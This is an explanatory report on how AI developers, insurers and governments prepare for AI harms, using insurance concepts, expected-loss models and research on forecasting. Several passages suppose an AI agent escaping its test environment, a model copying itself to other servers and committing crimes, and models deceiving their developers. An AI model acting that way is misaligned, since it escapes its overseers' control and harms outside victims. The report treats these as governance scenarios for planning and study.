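# Preparedness of Firms and Regulators for AI Harms Before Incidents Occur

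## What it means to prepare for AI harm before it happens

Preparedness for AI harm means the plans, legal powers, money, supplies and practice that companies and public bodies put in place before an AI system does serious damage, to limit that damage. The idea comes from disaster management. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), part of the United Nations' vocabulary for disasters, defines the term to include contingency planning, stocks of equipment, arrangements for evacuation and public information, and field exercises, all with legal and budgetary backing.

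People disagree about whether AI developers, insurers and governments will prepare for AI harms in time. Some think societies usually deal with dangers they can see coming, because those who stand to lose have reason to act early. Others think institutions act only after a disaster, when the harm done by waiting is plain.

Some measures work only if they are in place before an incident. A homeowner cannot insure a house against a fire that has already started, and a company cannot go back and record what its model was doing if nobody had set up logging. The European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, warns that the signs of a serious AI incident are scattered and short-lived, and may be gone by the time a developer learns of it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that some failures could happen faster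 than people can decide how to respond, and recommends installing automatic cut-offs beforehand, modeled on the trading halts that interrupt a stock market crash.

Institutions take longer to build than cut-offs do. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and AI is spreading much faster than that. Some opportunities may also close. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief window in which AI can give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers.

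Acting early also has drawbacks. An organisation can spend heavily on preparing for the wrong event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists the difficulty of preparing for unknown incidents among the main obstacles. Mengesha adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms reduce a warning system's credibility and increase pressure to relax the standard.

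A kitchen fire shows the difference between prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. Sound wiring and a watched pan are prevention, because they make a fire less likely. A smoke alarm, an extinguisher by the door and a current insurance policy are preparedness, because they limit the harm to the household if a fire starts but don't make one less likely. Response is using the extinguisher and calling the fire brigade. Recovery is claiming on the insurance, rebuilding the kitchen and, ideally, improving the wiring.

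With an AI model, prevention includes testing before release and keeping the system off the open internet. Preparedness means having a switch that can cut the system off, a person on call who is authorized to use it, and a fund for the people the system harms. Response means using the switch and warning outsiders. Recovery includes checking that the system is secure before turning it back on. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published for developers in October 2026, makes that check a separate stage.

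Some governments group prevention with preparedness. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China's Emergency Response Law puts both into a single first phase, ahead of early warning, response and recovery. The American agencies likewise list limits on what an AI agent can reach under the heading "Prepare". A narrower meaning, readiness to respond, is more useful when a company offers its safety testing as proof that it is prepared. Testing makes incidents less likely, but it doesn't tell people what to do when one happens. The most capable AI systems will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

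### The harms at issue, and what counts as an incident

In a cyberattack, people use AI models, or AI agents act on their own, to find software flaws and break into computer systems. Biological misuse means a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer, and people could rein it in again only at enormous expense, if at all. Financial disruption could follow if automated agents compete for funds so fast that they drain markets of ready money before people can step in. Liability for faulty output is the most familiar of these harms. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives the example of law firms that paid fines for citing court cases that AI had invented.

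These harms vary enormously in size. In 2025, a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over one fatal crash involving Tesla's driving software, according to EconoFact. For larger losses, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites disasters that did not involve AI: roughly $10 billion worldwide for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, tens of billions for the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage, and roughly $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States alone. A company can cover a loss the size of the Tesla award from revenue or insurance, but no company could cover one the size of the pandemic's.

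An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The distinction follows the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, in which an intergovernmental expert group separates an "AI incident" from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident.

Official definitions of an incident vary, so one authority could report a dozen incidents in a year for which another reports none, even if they agree on what happened. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, that is a near miss in the sense just given. NIST, NSA and CISA would call it a "control incident", because their term covers any significant action that breaks the operator's controls without instruction, whether or not it harms an outside party. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on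 large AI developers, defines incidents more narrowly. In the California State Assembly's published wording, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers.

### Who prepares, and with what

Only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can take certain steps quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that a response plan specify in advance when to take some of these steps: freezing further training of a model, cutting off customers' access, and going back to an earlier version.

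The share filing that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in October 2026 describes what developers stand to lose. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages and include the damage that a serious incident at another developer could do to Anthropic, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company names liability, regulatory costs and the loss of customers' trust. The company also tells investors that holding a model back for more testing could weaken its competitive position. Companies write such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list of risks is good evidence that a company has foreseen them, but not that it has acted on them.

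Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, and a large enough misjudgment can ruin them. They can refuse customers, inspect them, charge them more, or require safety measures as a condition of cover. Trout, a research fellow at an AI insurance start-up, credits insurers with spreading fire-prevention practices in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and funding the development of crash-safety ratings for cars. These cases show that insurers sometimes make a technology safer, though Trout concedes that they don't do so by default.

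Public bodies, meaning governments, regulators and emergency services, have to deal with whatever the other actors cannot. If a developer owes more in damages than it owns, victims and taxpayers pay the difference. Insurers can also leave governments with a problem. Trout recounts that after insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, they cut back or stopped selling terrorism cover. Building projects stalled because lenders required that cover, and the US government had to supply it at subsidised rates. Governments also have powers that no company has: they can compel disclosure, order a shutdown and requisition supplies. But no single actor has authority everywhere, and Mengesha points out that a good response would also need cloud providers and the operators of power grids and similar infrastructure.

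All of them have the same three instruments to choose from: contingency planning, risk pricing and stockpiling.

A contingency plan states in writing who will do what, with what authority and resources, if a named event occurs. The UN terminology, as it appears in *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, calls for planners to base these plans on scenarios and to update and exercise them regularly. In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises to take a stated measure once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These commitments resemble contingency plans, but they are triggered by a test result rather than an emergency.

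Risk pricing means putting a figure on a possible loss and making someone pay it in advance. The figure is useful even to people who buy no insurance, because somebody has to think the event through to produce it. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes an exercise of this kind run by the US terrorism insurance programme. Officials invent a disaster, such as a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms at once, and ask insurers what their total losses would be.

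Stockpiling means setting aside resources that will be scarce during an emergency, such as masks and medicines. Money counts too, whether a government holds it in a fund or a developer reserves it for lawsuits.

The best way to prepare depends on the harm. Court citations invented by AI are frequent and cost little each time, so insurers can learn to price the risk. For an engineered pathogen, which might appear once or never, a stockpile of protective equipment does more good than an insurance payout.

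### The vocabulary of insurance

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover against lawsuits. It pays an insurer a premium, the price of the policy, and makes a claim when it suffers a loss. The policy contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove named kinds of loss from the cover. An exclusion can mean that a valid policy doesn't cover the losses the customer is worried about. Some insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

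The insurer in this example may be willing to risk only $100 million on any one customer. That limit is its capacity, which Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, defines as the largest amount an insurer can issue on a given risk or the total volume of business it will accept. To cover the other $900 million, the developer can look for more insurers, or its insurer can pass part of the risk, along with part of the premium, to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurance companies. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, published by US state regulators, calls the insurer that passes on the risk the "ceding company".

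Reinsurance spreads a loss but doesn't reduce it, and insurers and reinsurers have limited capital to pay claims. Losses that vary widely from year to year use up capacity fastest because insurers must hold more capital against them. AI may well produce such losses, since one flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of its users to file claims in the same week. In its filing, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes.

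Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss, is the standard objection to relying on insurers for safety. Trout accepts the objection but argues that an insurer's incentive to prevent losses across everyone it covers can outweigh it. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for that, and so spends too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire prevented, so it has reason to push for the work. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how many of the likely victims one insurer covers.

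A company that cannot buy enough insurance may set up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent. The captive provides money for losses, but no outsider questions how the company manages its risks. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. If several AI developers formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want to know how the others behave. Trout favours this arrangement for catastrophic risks and cites the American nuclear industry, where a mutual covers some of the risk.

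### Six questions for any claim of preparedness

Almost any organisation will say that it takes risks seriously, so this report uses the same six questions to test whether developers, insurers and governments are prepared for AI harm.

1. Is there a plan? It has to name an event and the steps that follow. A general promise to act responsibly doesn't qualify.
2. Is there a trigger? Someone must be able to tell from an observable sign that the moment has come. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to fix their indicators and a severity score in advance.
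3. Does someone have authority? An engineer who spots trouble at three in the morning needs either the right to shut down a profitable model or the telephone number of a person who has it. In nuclear safety and pandemic planning, as Mengesha notes, institutions assign these roles beforehand.
4. Are there resources? Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organisation would file its trigger, its intended action and the resources it has committed, because announcements that cost nothing are easy to break.
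5. Has anyone rehearsed it? Drills turn up the expired password and the two agencies that each thought the other was in charge.
6. Does anyone outside check? NIST, NSA and CISA recommend independent auditors. An organisation that marks its own work has every reason to be generous.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a checklist for states, overlaps with these questions. It asks whether a country has an emergency plan that covers AI and explicit arrangements between agencies, and whether it has run exercises with AI scenarios and dealt with real AI incidents since 2024. A country can gain practice from real incidents as well as drills, though it can hardly be blamed for having had no incident to handle.

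These questions have to be adapted for an insurer. The policy is the plan, and the event it covers is the trigger. Whoever can approve a payment has the authority, and the resources are capital and reinsurance. The closest equivalent to a rehearsal is estimating the losses from a hypothetical disaster, and the insurance regulator provides the outside check.

A developer or government may keep a sound plan confidential because publishing the details could help an attacker. Outsiders cannot give credit for a plan they haven't seen, but they also cannot conclude that it doesn't exist, so their answer to several of the six questions will sometimes have to be "unknown".

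## What theories of expectation predict about shocks

The view that people usually deal with the dangers they can see coming rests on a simple economic model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its AI agents will damage customers' computer systems this year, and that the damage would cost the company $100 million. Its expected loss is the probability times the cost, or $10 million. For $1 million it can install logging and an off switch, which would halve the damage and reduce the expected loss by $5 million. A second $1 million would pay for engineers on call, who would cut the damage from $50 million to $30 million and save another $2 million in expected loss. A third $1 million would cut the damage only to $22 million, saving $0.8 million, which is less than it costs. The company therefore spends $2 million.

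The company chooses the spending x that minimizes x + p·L(x), where p is the probability of the harm and L(x) is the loss if the harm happens after that spending. If spending can vary smoothly, the best x satisfies −p·L′(x) = 1, so the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar. The same logic applies to spending that lowers p.

Suppose a second company faces the same danger but puts the chance at 1%. It expects the first $1 million of spending to save only $0.5 million, so it spends nothing. If agents go wrong at both companies, the first loses $30 million and the second loses $100 million. An anticipated shock, a harmful event that those affected had expected and could have prepared for, should therefore do less damage than an unanticipated one of the same kind.

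The first company still loses $30 million, even though it was right not to spend more. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents. The last weaknesses cost the most to remove, so at some point removing another costs more than the losses it would prevent. An incident alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

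Hurricanes offer a test of the model because some forecasts are more accurate than others. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied the hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. They found that forecasts drive spending on protection, and that total damage rises significantly when forecasters underestimate a storm. Improvements in forecasting since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, an average of $2 billion per storm. This is good evidence that anticipation reduces damage, but hurricanes are a favourable case because they come every year and people know what to do about them.

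Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same rule to a whole society facing a risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of how much the risk falls when spending rises, the size of the risk, and the value of a life. His cautious assumptions are that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% (a factor of 0.01), that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, which together give a ratio of 1.8%. In most of his simulations a country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, though the right amount is zero if the risk is low and the money would do little good.

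Actual spending is far below that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and calls the underinvestment colossal. Spending would have had to grow several thousandfold since then to reach 1% of American GDP. Such low spending could also mean that most people don't believe in the risk, or that those who could pay would see little of the benefit. Jones's model shows what a society should do if it holds a certain belief and acts as one person, so it isn't a forecast of what a society will do.

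### Why incidents come from the hazards people missed

Preparation also changes which hazards cause harm. Suppose ten hazards each have a 10% chance of causing an incident if nobody does anything. People anticipate eight of them and cut the chance of each to 1%, but they miss the other two, which stay at 10%. The expected number of incidents is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 from the anticipated hazards and 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 from the missed ones, or 0.28 in all. The two missed hazards therefore account for about 71% of expected incidents.

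The institutions in this example prepared for eight of the ten hazards and prevented 72% of the incidents that would otherwise have happened. A journalist who studied only the remaining incidents would still conclude that hazards usually take institutions by surprise. That impression is even more skewed if preparation also limits the damage. If an incident costs $30 million when the hazard was anticipated and $100 million when it was missed, the two missed hazards account for 89% of the expected losses.

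These shares depend on how well preparation works. If it cuts the probability of each of the eight hazards only to 5%, they produce 0.40 expected incidents, and the missed hazards account for a third of the total. The shares also depend on all ten hazards starting out equally likely, but people tend to notice the most likely hazards first. If preparation had cut the eight from 40% to 4% each, they would still cause more expected incidents than the two that people missed.

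Officials can also use the selection effect as an excuse by saying, after any surprise, that they had all the other dangers under control. Checking that claim requires a list of hazards made before the incidents, including hazards that never caused one, and a record of what people did about each hazard.

### Worry that people can see coming

The model assumes that people hold sensible expectations. If people can already tell that they will be more worried later, that is one sign that their expectations aren't sensible.

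Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, P(H) = P(H|E)·P(E) + P(H|not E)·P(not E). Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who objected in 1631 that witch-hunters took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. Under the rule, if one raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

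Suppose a regulator believes there is a 10% chance of a serious AI incident in the next five years. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that something alarming, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment, will happen in the next few months, and that it would raise her estimate to 30%. If nothing alarming happens, her estimate has to fall to y, where 0.10 = 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × y, so y is about 3.3%.

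Many people in her position would stay at 10% after a few quiet months. If she does too, the average of her possible future beliefs is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%, so she should believe 15% today. The increase from 10% to 15% would make the third $1 million measure in the company's example worth buying, because it would then save $1.2 million of expected loss.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, thinks that many people, himself included, have underestimated how worried they would be by AI progress they already expected. He noticed that each new AI model made people more worried about catastrophe, even those who had expected the model to be good. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their overall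 estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But it is hard to fear a model that doesn't exist yet, so they might guess 20% instead of 50%, which gives 18% overall. If the model then turns out to be scary smart, they jump to 50%.

Carlsmith shows how the mistake could cost money. Someone making it would agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, and they expect it to be worth $20 by then. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30. An insurer that promises future cover at a price it set in calmer times runs the same risk.

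He made this mistake himself in 2021, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk justified, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

Carlsmith also gives a rule of thumb: nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will grow x-fold. If someone at 1% thought they would probably be at 2% later, the average of their possible later estimates would already be above 1%, since no estimate can fall below zero. The rule is a problem for people who wait for a particular sign before raising their estimate. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who will stay below one in a thousand until a leading journal publishes the case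 for concern. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would move the sceptic above 1%, then the estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

People don't have to act on every worry immediately. A developer can reasonably keep a model running until a test result meets the condition for stopping, as in an if-then commitment, provided that it can stop quickly enough. To do so, it needs to build a way to shut the model down before the result arrives.

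### When growing worry is reasonable

Carlsmith doesn't treat every predictable change of mind as an error. He gives the example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger on a river boat. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Her risk of death is now 8%, but she will probably pass no sign, and then it will rise to 10%. So she can predict that she will probably become more worried, even though she will probably survive. The 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would cut the risk to zero, offsets the likely rise to 10%.

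Someone who thinks very capable AI is likely but catastrophe is unlikely may be in the same position as the passenger. Each year that AI progress doesn't stall is like passing the spot without seeing a sign. But the comparison works only if the passenger can't hear from a distance whether the waterfall is big. The comparison also limits how far her worry can rise. If she jumps to 50% when no sign appears, her earlier estimate of 8% was too low.

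Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a rational forecast can trend steadily in one direction, though many people assume such a trend must be a mistake. The expected changes only have to average out to zero. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date often falls a little each day as time runs out, with a small chance of a big jump up. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes the reverse for AI, where worry rises a little each year that nobody works out how to make AI safe, with a small chance that somebody does and worry falls sharply. One reader added that a steady rise can also come from counting the same evidence more than once. If ten colleagues become worried one after another because of a single report, someone who treats each of them as fresh evidence will end up too worried, and should then become less worried.

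Carlsmith's essay says that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth, but one reader pointed out that if the waterfall is at the very end of the river, every quiet mile moves the passenger's beliefs away from the truth. Carlsmith was also relaxed about his worry rising and falling from day to day. Another reader calculated that someone with consistent beliefs should see a less than 0.5% chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

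A third reader asked who had done anything differently after changing their mind. This objection matters most for preparedness, because even a perfectly accurate probability estimate reduces damage only if someone acts on it by spending money or changing a procedure.

Expecting to be afraid later can also be a poor guide to risk. Carlsmith accepts that a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. Garfinkel goes further in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. He thinks it can be reasonable for people who first hear a plausible argument that something could threaten human survival to give about a 10% chance that it is a major threat. In about nine cases out of ten, a clearer understanding would then make them less worried. Researchers can use tested models and historical data to rule out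 many possibilities about climate change, but for AI they have had to rely more on abstract arguments and loose analogies, so the worry persists.

Garfinkel doesn't conclude that the worry is irrational, since nobody can rule out the one case in ten. One reader thought 10% was too high a starting point for a danger that merely sounds plausible, and estimated closer to 2%. On either figure, most precautions against speculative dangers will look excessive in hindsight, even if they were sensible at the time.

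### Forecasts that leave out the response

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, which he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to head off a revolution, and predictions that the world would run out of resources. The bias arises partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions, which are what the speaker would bet on, with warnings, which are what the speaker thinks will happen if nobody acts.

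People who want to prevent a disaster have a reason to predict it outright instead of warning what will happen if nobody acts. Such a warning doesn't frighten people much, because they expect somebody to act. A flat prediction is more frightening, and if it scares people into preventing the disaster, it turns out to be false. Schubert calls such predictions self-defeating and suggests that this may be why people make them.

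*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average answer was 21.5% if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Both numbers are conditional, so a forecast must weight them by how likely those efforts are. Someone who thinks the efforts have a 60% chance of being made should forecast 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 21.5%, or about 16%. Quoting 21.5% as the forecast would be sleepwalk bias, and quoting 12% would be complacent. The survey deliberately left the "pragmatic" efforts vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

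Schubert offers sleepwalk bias as one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons may outweigh. He notes that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating if they lead people to relax. Readers responded with examples of disasters that people failed to stop. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders trusted the authorities to keep the system stable. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only that it happens as often as people expect.

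The examples can't settle that question, because both sides chose them from memory. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how each turned out. That would be a much better test, though hard to carry out.

The discussion did lead Schubert to list the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to react.
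- It is unclear whether it will happen at all.
- It doesn't feel pressing enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
- The people who would have to act are in conflict, or each hopes that someone else will pay.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

AI harms differ in how many of these conditions they meet. Lawyers who cite invented court cases get caught within weeks and bear the consequences themselves, so his argument gives good reason to expect them to adapt. Loss of control, by contrast, could meet all five conditions.

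### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that when preparation works, people may later decide it was unnecessary. For example, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. The year 2000 then arrived with little disruption, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

The ten hazards show why this mistake is easy to make. After preparation, each of the eight anticipated hazards has a 1% chance of causing an incident. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^8, or about 92%. If all eight had been imaginary, it would be 100%. A finance minister who sees eight budgets and no incidents therefore has almost no way to tell whether the hazards were real and preparation reduced them, or whether they never existed. Without preparation, the chance of no incidents would have been only 43%, but the minister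 does not observe that case.

Governments are therefore likely to cut the budget for protection just when the protection is working. Protection can also encourage people to take new risks. When a levee keeps a flood plain dry for years, people build houses there, and a flood that gets over the levee then does more damage than it would have done before the houses were built.

The paradox also makes wasteful spending hard to identify, since anyone who spent money on a danger that never existed can claim that the spending prevented it. Researchers can test such claims by comparing places or times that differed in how well they prepared, as Molina and Rudik did with accurate and inaccurate hurricane forecasts. Near misses also give engineers evidence that a danger was real and that the barrier against it was worth building.

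### What the model takes for granted

The anticipated-shock model applies only when people share an expectation, and for AI they don't. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Carlsmith quotes a sceptic, David Thorstad, who put it at one in five million. Preparation depends on what whoever controls the budget believes, so an average estimate can be misleading. If half of all companies believe there is a 20% chance of some harm and the other half believe there is no chance, the average is 10%, but half of them will have done nothing to prepare if the harm occurs.

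Firms and regulators also have to expect a shock early enough to prepare for it. A hurricane forecast gives people time to board up windows but not to build a sea wall. Similarly, a month's warning would let an AI developer restrict access to a model, but would be too short to train a response team.

Finally, whoever pays for the preparation has to benefit from it. If customers of the company in the earlier example would bear $80 million of the $100 million loss, the first $1 million of preparation, which halves the damage, would save the company only $1 million of expected loss, so it would just break even. The second $1 million would save the company only $0.4 million, so it wouldn't spend that money. An incident would then cause at least $50 million of damage, when it could have caused $30 million, even though everyone involved expected the harm and had time to act.

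Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel (2014), in *The political economy of natural disaster damage*, expect countries with frequent, severe natural hazards to invest more in protection and so to lose less in a disaster of a given strength. But they also argue that individuals underinvest, partly because of collective action problems, and that governments have their own incentives to delay costly measures. For AI, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

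### What evidence could bear out or refute

If people prepare for the AI harms they expect, several things should be true, and each could turn out false.

1. Plans, money and legal powers should appear after credible forecasts and before the first serious incident. If they mostly appear in the months after incidents, institutions are reacting to harm.
2. Among incidents of similar kind and scale, those that people had forecast should do less damage. If forecast and unforeseen incidents do equal damage, the forecasts changed nothing that mattered.
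3. Serious incidents should come disproportionately from hazards that were missing from earlier lists, or low on them. If most come from the dangers at the top of everyone's list, then either preparation was weak or those dangers were far more likely to begin with.
4. An event that forecasters thought likely should change plans, and the prices of shares and bonds, only a little. If a widely predicted warning shot, meaning a limited but visible incident, sets off a rush of new measures, people had not acted on what they claimed to believe.
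5. Preparation should be best where the organisation that pays for it would also bear the loss. If companies prepare just as well for harms that fall on strangers, then something other than self-interest, such as regulation or conscience, is at work.

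## How commercial incentives distort firms' estimates of risk

A company can believe that a disaster is likely and still spend little on preventing it, because other people would bear most of the loss. It can also misjudge the probability, or judge it correctly and tell outsiders something else. These problems need different remedies, because better evidence won't change the behaviour of a company that already estimates the risk correctly, and making a company pay for its accidents does little if its managers sincerely expect none.

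Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used the economics of accidents to list the reasons firms take too little care, and then looked for them among frontier developers. He found that incentives to take care are weakest for large accidents that hurt strangers. If a model gives a law firm invented citations, the firm can switch to another model, so the developer loses money even if nobody sues. But if a model under test copies itself to other servers and commits crimes there, the victims were never customers and can't take their business elsewhere. The developer's care then depends mostly on what the victims could win in court.

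### When a firm can lose only what it has

A company is judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more in damages than it has. Such a company has no reason to worry about the damages it couldn't pay.

Society's expected loss from an accident is the probability of the accident times the harm it would cause. The owners' expected loss is that probability times either the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. A 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm is therefore an expected loss of $10 billion for society but only $1 billion for the owners of a company worth $100 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the accident happens, victims and taxpayers bear the other $900 billion.

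Suppose the company could halve the probability by spending $2 billion. This would cut society's expected losses by $5 billion but the owners' by only $0.5 billion, so they would refuse. The owners have even less reason to pay for preparedness in the narrow sense, which means limiting harm once an incident has begun. A response team that could hold the harm to $200 billion would cut society's expected losses by $8 billion but the owners' by nothing, because a $200 billion claim would ruin them just as a $1 trillion claim would.

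Trout reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect, but he also describes two complications. One is that if an accident ruins a company, the money it spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to the victims. At a 1% risk of ruin, each dollar of prevention therefore costs the owners 99 cents. At a 40% risk, it would cost them 60 cents and they might even take too much care, but the discount is trivial for rare disasters.

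Bankrupt owners also lose the profits they would have earned later. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric worked out that the effect of this depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the company. If the main threat is lawsuits, the company may take more care than society would want. If the main threat is running out of money, it takes even less care than the formula predicts. For example, if $1 billion of safety spending raised the chance of commercial failure by one percentage point, the owners of a $100 billion company would lose an expected $1 billion on top of the spending itself. Firms with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, but tight budgets could explain that even if firms don't weigh their chances of survival.

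Trout tested whether AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he thought was about the most a company could insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

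Those figures soon became outdated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. The company could now pay $20 billion in cash, but it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and victims' claims might have to compete with those contracts for money.

Trout concludes that other distortions matter more than judgment-proofness for the largest developers. His conclusion is convincing for a $20 billion liability, but he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and a catastrophe might cost far more. A $1 trillion liability would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

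### Rivals and rescuers

Trout describes frontier AI as a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Suppose three more months of testing would reduce each of two developers' expected losses by $1 billion. A developer that waits alone has a 5% chance of losing a $50 billion market to the other, for an expected cost of $2.5 billion. Both therefore release without the extra testing. If both had waited, neither would have fallen behind the other, and each would have been $1 billion better off.

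Anthropic's public position fits this pattern. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors in October that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its models to improve their successors, and that it would not slow down alone. Someone who fears the technology and expects rivals to keep developing it could sincerely hold both positions. But an offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until the others agree, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. An actual delay is better evidence, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026.

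Rivals can also copy safety research. If a new technique costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $0.6 billion to each of five developers, it is worth $3 billion in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. Competition can make this worse, because a developer with a smaller share of the market has fewer sales to spread a fixed cost over. One study that Trout cites found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

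AI developers also share a reputation. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the public turned against nuclear power in general, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer. Each would therefore benefit from precautions taken by the others but would prefer to leave the expense to them.

Governments add to the problem because they cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse. Before 2008, banks that were too big to fail took risks because they expected to be rescued. If the owners of the $100 billion company expect a rescue to save half their stake, their expected loss from the 1% risk falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. This weakens their incentive to reduce the risk, even if the rescue never comes. A government could charge companies for this protection according to their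 risk, but it would have to price the risk well. The US terrorism insurance programme charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that insurers in the programme take less care than those in comparable foreign schemes.

Managers may care about a shorter period than the company's owners do. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before it happens, so cutting the safety budget will probably look like a good decision for as long as that manager is in the job.

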